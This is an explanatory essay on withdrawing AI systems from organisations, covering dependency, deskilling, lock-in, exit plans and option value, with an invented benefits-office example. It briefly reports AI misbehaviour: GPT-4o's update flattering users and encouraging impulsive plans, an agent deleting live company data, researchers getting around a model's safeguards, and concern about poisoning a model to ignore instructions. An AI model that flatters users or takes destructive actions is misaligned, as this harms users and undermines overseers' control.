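# Keeping AI deployments removable: dependency, lost skills, lock-in and the option to withdraw

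## What removing an AI system involves

Removing, or withdrawing, an AI system means taking it out of a process, whatever replaces it. The process may be answering customers, writing software, reading medical scans or deciding who receives a benefit. Many of the systems now used for this work are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code. Most organisations rent them over the internet from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and either side can end the arrangement.

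Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that AI governance rules focus on systems in operation and treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown, even though staff, records and routines have changed since the system was introduced. For example, an office that laid off half its clerks when it adopted an AI system would still be without them after cancelling the subscription.

### Four kinds of removal

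Rollback returns the organisation to an earlier version of the same system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The old version still existed, OpenAI controlled the whole deployment, and users had had only days to build anything around the new version.

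Replacement puts another AI system or supplier in the same role. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how the Pentagon set out to do this, giving itself six months to clear Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks. A return to a method without AI gives the task back to people and older tools, as a Finnish accounting firm found after it gave up its automation software. Closing the service means the organisation stops doing the work at all. For example, a clinic might drop its automated symptom checker and offer patients nothing in its place.

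*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) uses "abandonment" for a decision from above to discontinue a harmful system, usually after pressure from below. It separates this from repair, which keeps the automation and tries to improve it. By that distinction, a rollback is closer to repair. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Decommission*, also distinguishes between decommissioning an entire production system and retiring one model inside it. The difference matters because an organisation that changes models every few months may never have tried to work without one.

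Switching to another AI model can be much easier than working without one. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept running, so customers could easily redirect their requests, in technical terms, to an older one, Opus 4.8. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check first whether customer commitments, data-handling limits, validation procedures or sector rules required a fresh review. Returning to manual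 methods would have been much harder for a firm whose staff could no longer do the work without a model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the episode tested whether firms could replace a model but barely tested whether they could work without one.

Some effects of an AI system remain however it is removed. Frimpong points out that organisations often feed a system's outputs back into their own records, where its classifications continue to affect decisions. Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Removing the algorithm stopped new flags but did not correct the old ones, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

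### Why an organisation would need to remove one

The most obvious reason to remove an AI system is a defect, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. Another is a security breach, in which an intruder takes control of the system or someone gets around its safeguards. The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards on Fable 5. That security concern led to a legal ban, which led the supplier to withdraw the system, all within one afternoon for customers.

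Suppliers also withdraw for their own reasons. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, a programming tool, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would comply with the service agreements. The proposed cut-off date was 12 November 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*), giving users about ten weeks from the end of August. Users with their own OpenAI access key could still use the models in Cursor, but several of the tool's most convenient features work only with access that Cursor arranges.

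Price can also force removal, since a supplier may charge little at first and more once its customers depend on the system. Finally, there may be evidence that the system pursues aims its users did not intend. The GPT-4o episode was a mild and visible case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

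The reason for removing an AI system limits the ways to do it. Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault that an update introduced, but it doesn't help if earlier versions share the fault or if the supplier withdraws all its products. If one company's models are banned, the organisation can switch to a replacement, but if AI is banned for a task, it must do the work manually or stop doing it. The reason also determines whether the old system can keep running while the organisation prepares. It can after a price rise, if the organisation pays the higher price, but not after a legal order that takes effect immediately.

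### Dependency, lost skills and lock-in

Dependency is the degree to which a process fails or degrades when the AI system is absent. A fallback is the people, methods and tools that can do the work without the system. An organisation with a strong fallback can use AI all day and still have low dependency, so heavy use alone is a poor measure of dependency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system and still find stopping it very difficult because it has no workable alternative.

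People become unable to act as a fallback through deskilling or never-skilling, terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing together. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse after the task is automated. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill because automation took over the task before the person learned it. A deskilled worker may recover the skill with practice, but someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning and may need a teacher who still knows how.

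A switching cost is the one-off money, time and retraining needed to move from one system or supplier to another. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the everyday examples of closing one bank account and opening another, and of learning a new software package. A switching cost arises whenever a buyer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that users stay even when they would prefer an alternative. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, add that lock-in stops customers from changing supplier when circumstances change, including unexpectedly. Because sellers can charge locked-in customers more later, they compete for new customers with low introductory prices.

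Lost skill can make an AI system harder to remove. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population of workers who tend to copy their more successful peers, and whose skill grows with practice and decays with reliance on AI. In the model, workers who stop using AI are held back by their eroded skill, and more so the longer they have used it. A temporary period of low prices can therefore leave people relying on AI even after its advantage has returned to its original level. These results come from equations and simulations, not from measurements in real workplaces.

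An exit plan is a written and preferably tested plan for withdrawing a system within a stated time while essential work continues. Government agencies already ask for parts of such a plan. NIST, the US standards agency, includes procedures for phasing AI out safely in its framework for managing AI risk. In *Statement 40*, the Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to analyse how decommissioning would affect their operations, so that they can identify dependencies and the alternatives that would keep a service going.

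A written exit plan is credible only if the organisation could carry it out in the time available and others believe that it would. Their belief matters because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has little reason to keep its prices down.

### Two tests of feasibility

Withdrawal passes the time test if the organisation can complete it before the harm becomes unacceptable. If the system can safely stay on during the preparations, the limit is how long the organisation can tolerate its fault or its price. If the system has to be switched off at once, the limit is how long the organisation can do without the work.

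UK financial regulators call that second length of time an impact tolerance. The FCA's *impact tolerance*, a glossary entry from the Financial Conduct Authority, defines it as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in time and any other relevant metrics, before further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, looks instead at the point where disruption threatens the firm's own soundness, so the same outage can have two deadlines.

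Time alone may be too crude a measure, a warning from the regulators that the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Impact tolerance* reproduces, along with suggestions to count the transactions or customers affected. A service that is running at a fifth of its normal volume is up, in a sense. Hence the capacity test:

staff × unaided output per person ≥ essential workload

Unaided output is how much work one person completes in a day, at acceptable quality, without the AI system. Essential workload is the work that cannot wait. An organisation needs to measure both, but one that has used AI for years may have no recent figure for unaided output.

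### An invented benefits office

Suppose an office received 1,000 claims a day and had 100 caseworkers, who each handled 10. Two years after bringing in an AI system, it has 30 caseworkers, who can each handle 8 claims a day without the system. Of the 1,000 daily claims, 300 are urgent because the claimant cannot pay for food or rent. If the office withdrew the system tomorrow, it could handle only 240 claims a day, which is 60 fewer than the number of urgent ones.

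| Situation | Caseworkers | Unaided claims per person | Claims per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Day of withdrawal | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| Enough for urgent claims | 38 | 8 | 304 |
| Enough for all claims | 125 | 8 | 1,000 |

The office can't handle 60 of its urgent claims each day. At 8 claims per person per day, it needs 8 more trained people (7.5, rounded up) to cover them. To handle all claims, it needs 95 more.

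Most of the lost capacity comes from staff leaving, not from deskilling. The 70 departed caseworkers account for 700 of the 760 claims lost a day, and the slower pace of those who remain accounts for the other 60. The shortfall in urgent claims is also 60, so if the remaining 30 caseworkers got back to 10 claims a day each, they could just cover the urgent work, with nobody off sick. Never-skilling would reduce capacity further. If 10 of the 30 joined after the AI arrived and cannot decide a claim alone, the office starts from 160 claims a day.

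The fall from 10 claims to 8 is made up, but a loss of a fifth is plausible. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* describes a 2025 study of specialists who routinely used AI in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%, also a loss of about a fifth. That was a loss of quality rather than speed, which a benefits office could also suffer if caseworkers kept up their pace but made more mistakes.

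The gap now lasts as long as it takes to hire and train new staff. If recruitment takes two months and training four, that is about 126 working days. If caseworkers take urgent claims in order of arrival and ignore the rest, the urgent queue grows by 60 claims a day, and the wait for a new claim grows by a quarter of a day each day. If urgent claimants can wait at most five working days, the office passes that limit after 20 working days. The new staff arrive about five months too late, so the shortage of capacity also makes the exit fail the time test. Meanwhile, the office leaves 700 ordinary claims a day untouched, and these have deadlines too. US federal rules require states to process most applications for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, within 45 days, as Good Morning America reported in a story about a Georgia couple who waited more than 120.

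Six months is a fair guess for this kind of work. Eligibility jobs require months of training, pay poorly and are hard to fill, according to a researcher interviewed in KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*. Massachusetts shows how a caseworker shortage affects people seeking benefits, although its shortage did not involve withdrawing an AI system. GBH (2025) reported that the average caseworker in the state's food-benefits agency had about 1,300 cases, compared with 800 to 900 before 2020, and that three-quarters of callers trying to reach a caseworker could not get through.

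Training also takes experienced people away from claims. If three of the 30 teach full time, capacity falls to 216 claims a day and the urgent shortfall rises from 60 a day to 84. Even without that loss, 7,560 urgent claims are waiting when the eight recruits start. The enlarged team can decide 304 claims a day while 300 arrive, so the backlog would take more than seven years to clear. Hiring 16 people instead of eight would clear it in a little over five months.

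## The view that failed AI gets withdrawn when it needs to be

The hypothetical benefits office got into trouble because it had let most of its caseworkers go and had no alternative to the AI system. On a more optimistic view, few organisations would end up in that position. Managers would not cut so many staff until the system had been shown to work, and if it failed later, they could send the claims to another system.

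Different people defend different parts of this view. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest account of several parts. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it. The essay is about AI's effects in general rather than withdrawal, and it leaves out military AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argues separately for keeping several suppliers.

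### Bad automation costs its owner money

An organisation that runs a faulty AI system pays for its mistakes in refunds, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a reason to stop using it even if nobody orders it to. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do.

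The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla was also aggressive, but in 2025 it was still unclear how much that would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause the commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample, though, and Cruise's failure involved a regulator as well as the market.

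Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* Many companies had rushed to automate their processes with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Narayanan said they were now recognising the limits and costs, and even legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes live company data.

Some AI failures are much harder to notice than a crashed car or a deleted database. The essay describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital that never compared the tool's alerts with its patients' outcomes could have kept using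 it without knowing it was failing.

The argument also holds only if the people who choose the system bear the consequences of its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they often don't. Nineteenth-century steamboat and mining companies neglected safety because other people bore the losses from accidents, and this stopped only when regulation shifted those losses to the companies. In the Dutch childcare case, most of the harm fell on wrongly accused families, who had no say in whether the tax authority used the algorithm.

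Cases where organisations knowingly kept a failing system would count against the argument, particularly if outsiders suffered the harm. A list of companies that reversed course can't settle the question, because it leaves out the failures that nobody noticed.

### One model can stand in for another

Most language models take written instructions and return text, and programs connect to them in similar ways, so a program can often switch suppliers with small changes. An organisation with accounts at three suppliers might therefore conclude that one of the models will always be available, and that it doesn't need staff who can do the work by hand.

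Michael argues for using several suppliers, but he does not say that human fallbacks are unnecessary. In September, he said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, so a user with only one supplier may be stuck with a model that has fallen behind.

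He had given a different reason in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that he worried a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to ignore instructions. He wanted every supplier on the same terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), an executive at the cloud computing company Oracle said defence officials were asking companies like his to make their services connect with others, to avoid lock-in.

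A second model may accept the same request but do the job worse. Breaking Defense reported that Michael told an audience Claude was particularly good at coding, while xAI's model was good with live content. An organisation can check for such differences in advance by running a sample of past cases through each model. But whoever compares the answers has to recognise a correct one, which requires some of the human skill the organisation hoped to do without.

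The argument also depends on suppliers not failing together. Suppose each of three suppliers is unavailable on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. All three would be down together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But if a shared problem, such as a failure at a data centre company they all rent from, also stopped all three on one day in 1,000, the organisation would be without any model about once every three years. Adding a fourth supplier that used the same data centres would not help.

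Different models can have the same flaws and run in the same data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Using several suppliers reduces this risk only if their models have different weaknesses. An outage or security flaw that hit several major suppliers at once would be evidence against the view that failed AI gets withdrawn when it needs to be. So would cases where organisations had a second supplier under contract and still could not switch in time.

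### AI can help with the switch itself

A newer argument is that AI makes it easier to switch software suppliers. Much of the work in switching is rewriting code built around the old supplier's product and converting data stored in that supplier's format. AI can do both, so the move takes less time. If this is right, lock-in should weaken as models improve.

How much time AI saves in a switch depends on how much of the work is writing code. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and fitting it into the customer's systems. In his view AI speeds up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. Suppose a move between suppliers divides up the same way and would take 90 days without AI, 30 of them spent on code. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, the move would still take 63 days, and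 it would take 60 even if the coding took no time.

Those proportions may change, since later models could speed up testing too. Organisations can check their own project records to see whether they have. If coding time has fallen sharply but switching suppliers takes about as long as it used to, AI has done little to reduce lock-in.

Even a large saving would mainly help with replacement, because rewriting code does not teach a caseworker how to decide a claim. However, while an organisation still has the AI system, it could use it to write ordinary software with fixed rules, which would keep running after the AI was gone. In the benefits office, a simple program that checked incomes against the legal limits might raise the number of claims each person could handle without the AI.

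### Adoption is slow enough for institutions to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the much slower process by which organisations change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

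That figure is now more than two years old, but some observers still see AI adoption as ordinary. Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that the way people are taking up generative AI is so normal that it is boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026).

Slow adoption would make withdrawal easier. An organisation that hands over one task at a time keeps its experienced staff for years and can find faults while people still remember the old method.

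Average AI use can hide organisations that depend heavily on it, however. If AI accounts for 1% of all work hours, one organisation in 50 could be doing half its work with AI while the rest do none. Slow adoption elsewhere would not help that organisation if its system failed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences, and called the rate of adoption a key thing to track. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing the adoption of coding agents as particularly rapid. Fortune reported that Michael acknowledged on a podcast that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon, although military uses fall outside the essay's claims.

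Competition could also speed up deployment. In Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asked whether a race with China might overwhelm the factors that usually slow deployment, and Narayanan called this "absolutely something to worry about". The argument would be much weaker if hospitals, courts or benefits agencies moved essential work to AI within a year or two and lost the staff who used to do it.

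Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience as well as slowness. They want governments to invest in the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, rather than restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already too widespread for such restrictions to hold, and that a society relying on them would be badly exposed if they failed. Some of the tools they recommend amount to small, automatic withdrawals. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, such as following a fixed rule. A circuit breaker stops operations when they pass a set limit. Stock exchanges began using circuit breakers more widely after a sudden crash in 2010.

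The two have since qualified parts of the argument. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Gradual loss of skill seems to be a diffuse risk. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to repeatedly improve itself.

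The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments' record on resilience is underwhelming and that such work takes investment and planning. Slow adoption gives an institution time to prepare a fallback in case it has to withdraw an AI system, but someone still has to pay for that preparation. If institutions had years of warning and still prepared nothing, that would be evidence that time alone is not enough.

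### Some skills may be worth losing

Paying staff to stay good at everything a machine does would use up part of the benefit of having it. Ships once needed rowers, but nobody keeps them on a container ship in case the engine fails, because the owner relies on repairs and tugs instead. Narayanan uses the change from rowing to steering to describe what AI is doing to his own field, where he expects people to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them. Programmers went through a similar change when they gave up writing machine code as better tools arrived, and he estimates that employment in software engineering grew by a factor of something like 10,000.

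Researchers who study skill loss accept some of this. Penttinen says in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that benefiting from technology requires letting go of obsolete skills. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen's co-author on a study of an accounting firm that lost its automation, says in iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that "the train has gone" and that progress requires accepting growing reliance. He is concerned with which skills to keep, and gives the example of airline pilots, who still need to be able to fly when the automation is unavailable or does the wrong thing. Penttinen sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over.

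Workers often like AI tools. Narayanan says that radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown, despite a prediction that AI would replace them. But someone can welcome a tool and still regret losing a skill, and he expects many AI researchers to be sad as deep technical knowledge loses its status. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. He advises mastering the task first, but employers may not want to pay for the time this takes.

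A skill is obsolete only if something better can do the job and will still be there when the organisation needs it. The benefits office therefore needs to know whether someone who can't decide a claim alone can still judge the system's decisions. A trial could test this by planting errors in the system's decisions and giving them to two groups of supervisors, one with years of experience deciding claims and one with none. If both groups caught the errors equally well, the office could let the old skill go, provided it had another system to turn to. If the inexperienced group missed many more, losing the skill would leave the office without a fallback and less likely to notice that the system needed to be withdrawn.

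## The view that removal has to be planned and paid for

The benefits office would have to spend money every year to keep its caseworkers able to decide claims without the AI system, not knowing whether the system would ever fail. Some writers think organisations have to accept that expense, because an organisation that prepares only after a failure will find that withdrawal takes too long or costs too much. The arguments for this view predate modern AI and come from a 1980 book about controlling technology, a 1983 paper about industrial automation, and economists' 1974 work on whether to develop wild land.

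### Control is cheapest when nobody knows what to fix

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

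Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious and change is hard, because so much else depends on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. An AI system becomes entrenched in much the same way, as other software starts to read its outputs and the people who used to do the work leave.

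*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than Collingridge suggested. Regulators often coped well when a new technology's risks worked in familiar ways, as with pollutants that chemists already understood. Even nuclear power, for Collingridge the clearest case of the dilemma, has a good safety record, according to the article. Engineers could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of plants, and technically competent organisations ran them. Risks have been harder to manage where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, or where the harm depends on how people respond to it. General-purpose AI looks like one of the harder cases, since people use it for almost anything and its effect on their skills depends on how they use it.

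### Make mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in applying it to AI, but he doubted that better forecasting would solve it. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, so he looked for decisions that would be easy to correct. He defined these as decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo the damage at little expense. Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his advice. Much of that advice applies to choices about an AI system.

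He recommended keeping options open, so that nobody depends on a single technology. The benefits office could refuse a long contract and keep deciding some claims by the old method. A single user cannot keep every option open. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that research may concentrate on a few AI designs, and that when their harms emerge it may be too late to switch to a less harmful one. He suggests that governments fund designs the market neglects.

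Collingridge also preferred systems that tolerate error, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result. An office following this advice would start with claims where a mistake causes a day's delay, and leave until later those where a mistake could make someone lose their home.

A third piece of advice was to keep systems controllable. Collingridge defined control cost as the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice was a mistake. Renting a model by the month fits this advice better than buying the machines to run one, but it also allows the supplier to end the service.

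To manage entrenchment, the office could limit how many other systems rely on the AI's outputs and keep its records in a format that other software can read. It would also need to track which of its staff keep their skills. In Lambiotte's model, two workforces with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up with one relying on AI and the other not, depending on whether the users or the non-users have the skill. An office could therefore get a reassuring average score on a skills test when it was about to lose its ability to work without the AI.

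Finally, Collingridge warned against very large units. He studied tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to correct. A benefits agency with ten regional offices could introduce AI one office at a time. If the first office had to withdraw it, the other nine would still have caseworkers who could help. The agency would give up some economies of scale.

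Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners forecast high growth in demand and built power stations in case it came. Consumers then used more electricity because the extra supply was available, so the forecast seemed right. Managers could fall into a similar trap if they expected AI to handle every claim within three years and therefore stopped training caseworkers. Three years later, nobody else would be able to do the work, so their prediction would seem correct.

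### Automation takes away the practice that its backup needs

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied what happens to the people who are supposed to take over when automation fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can, then leave a human operator to watch the process and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than routine control because the process is already behaving strangely, but the operator has spent months watching instead of practising.

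The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for that.

Watching is itself difficult. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to tell which of its decisions are bad.

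Bainbridge foresaw never-skilling too. The people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and adds that experts also rely on these agents too much, especially just outside their own field. Its example is an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

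She suggested that the system should shut the process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Otherwise, operators could practise by running the process by hand for a short period each shift, or on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until it is beyond control. Her last irony was that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators rarely get to intervene.

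Human skill can decline even under careful managers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that checks its work with people and an automated checker, and that foresees the loss of skill. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is running, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical illustration, people and checker together catch 86.8% of errors with the weakest checker and 99.3% with the best. But the organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice altogether. When the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

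These figures come from a model in which retraining starts immediately and narrows the gap to six percentage points within ten periods. The organisation can also tell its staff to flag anything doubtful. If they accept false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors on the first day without any extra skill. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the missed errors do before the training takes effect.

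A promise to retrain staff is therefore a weak substitute for skill they already have. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, training needs four periods to take effect and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period. An organisation that needs at least 100 units of skill has to start with about 137, because the stock shrinks three times before the training takes effect (100 ÷ 0.9³).

### What the option to withdraw is worth

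Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work from the same year, studied irreversible decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might turn out to contain very valuable genetic information. Once cleared, the forest can't be preserved later, so only preserving it now keeps both choices open. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting to find out, and it exists only if something learned in the meantime could change the decision.

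An organisation that keeps an AI system removable also pays to keep a choice open, but it can use the system in the meantime. In an invented example, a deployment has an 80% chance of being sound, which would gain the organisation 30. If the system proves harmful, the organisation loses 100, or 15 if it can remove the system. Keeping the system removable costs 6 in either case.

| | Sound (80%) | Harmful (20%) | Expected value |
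|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | +30 | −100 | +4 |
| Exit, at a cost of 6 | +24 | −21 | +15 |

The option to withdraw saves 85 if the system is harmful. The chance of that is one in five, so the option is worth up to 17 (0.2 × 85). If it costs 6, it is worth buying when the chance of harm is above about 7% (6 ÷ 85).

That calculation assumes the exit always works. If it worked only half the time, it would be worth 8.5, still more than it costs. If it worked one time in four, it would be worth 4.25, less than it costs. An exit plan that relies on people who have lost their skills may well fail too often to be worth its cost. And if the staff took so long to notice the harm that the loss was 60 instead of 15, even an exit that always worked would be worth only 8.

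How people learn about the harm affects how fast they should adopt AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever happened to the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks of AI over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans instead assumes that people discover harms by using AI. In that case, a removable system is worth trying sooner, even when its expected harms slightly outweigh its expected benefits.

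A simple example illustrates Gans's argument. A system brings in 10 a year and has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 30 of damage a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of 2 (10 − 0.4 × 30). If a year's use shows whether the system is harmful, and the organisation can remove it if it is, the expected gain in the second year is 6 (0.6 × 10), for a total of 4 over the two years. If the organisation has to keep the system, the expected result in the second year is another loss of 2. In a commentary on the same subject, Gans (2024) called for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, as a form of insurance.

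When a technology can't be scaled back, expanding it slowly can partly make up for that. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model such a technology, which people learn about both by using it and by waiting. The company that controls it doesn't bear all the harm it could do. They find that the best safeguard against the worst case is a cap on how fast the company can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Slower expansion now keeps open the option of stopping later at a smaller scale.

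### The cost is certain and the harm may never come

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy thinks this undermines Collingridge's case. If the future is as unpredictable as Collingridge claimed, nobody can show that mistakes will be common or serious enough to justify the expense. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, let alone whether it would be worth the money. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable.

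An organisation deciding about an AI system usually knows more than a carmaker did in 1908, and it doesn't need an exact forecast. In the invented deployment, it only has to judge whether the chance of serious harm is above or below 7%. By the same arithmetic, an exit is sometimes not worth funding. If withdrawal would save 8.5 instead of 85, the chance of harm would have to exceed 70% to justify spending 6. A tool that summarises meetings probably doesn't need a staffed fallback, but a system that decides who can pay the rent probably does. Croy reaches a similar position. He thinks prediction is possible by degrees, and he would require only that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct.

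Part of the spending may also pay off when nothing goes wrong. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Tewari, a venture investor, calls a deployment modular if the company can upgrade its parts or change suppliers without rebuilding the whole. Suppose the usefulness of the best available AI rises from 100 to 200. A company whose design captures 30% of the improvement gets to 130, and one that captures 90% gets to 190. A modular design that makes a supplier easy to leave also makes new models easy to adopt. This is a good argument for keeping replacement possible, but a much weaker one for keeping a manual fallback, because spare caseworkers don't become more productive when a better model comes out.

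### A fallback can use up the gains

If the benefits office saves money mainly by employing fewer caseworkers, keeping all the current ones would cancel most of the saving. In the invented deployment, the exit stops being worthwhile if the fallback also reduces the gain from a sound system by more than 13.75, or a little under half, because the expected value then falls below the 4 that the organisation would get without an exit.

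The problem gets worse as the AI improves. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that bears the full cost of its errors can guarantee that its staff will catch at least half of them during any interruption. The guarantee adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker AI checkers, because the staff are skilled enough anyway, but it adds about 15% with the best one.

But a fallback doesn't have to cover everything. The benefits office needs 38 caseworkers to handle its urgent claims by hand, and 125 to handle all of them. It could keep 38 practised at manual work and accept that other claimants would wait. This would save less than keeping only 30 caseworkers, but still much more than keeping the original 100.

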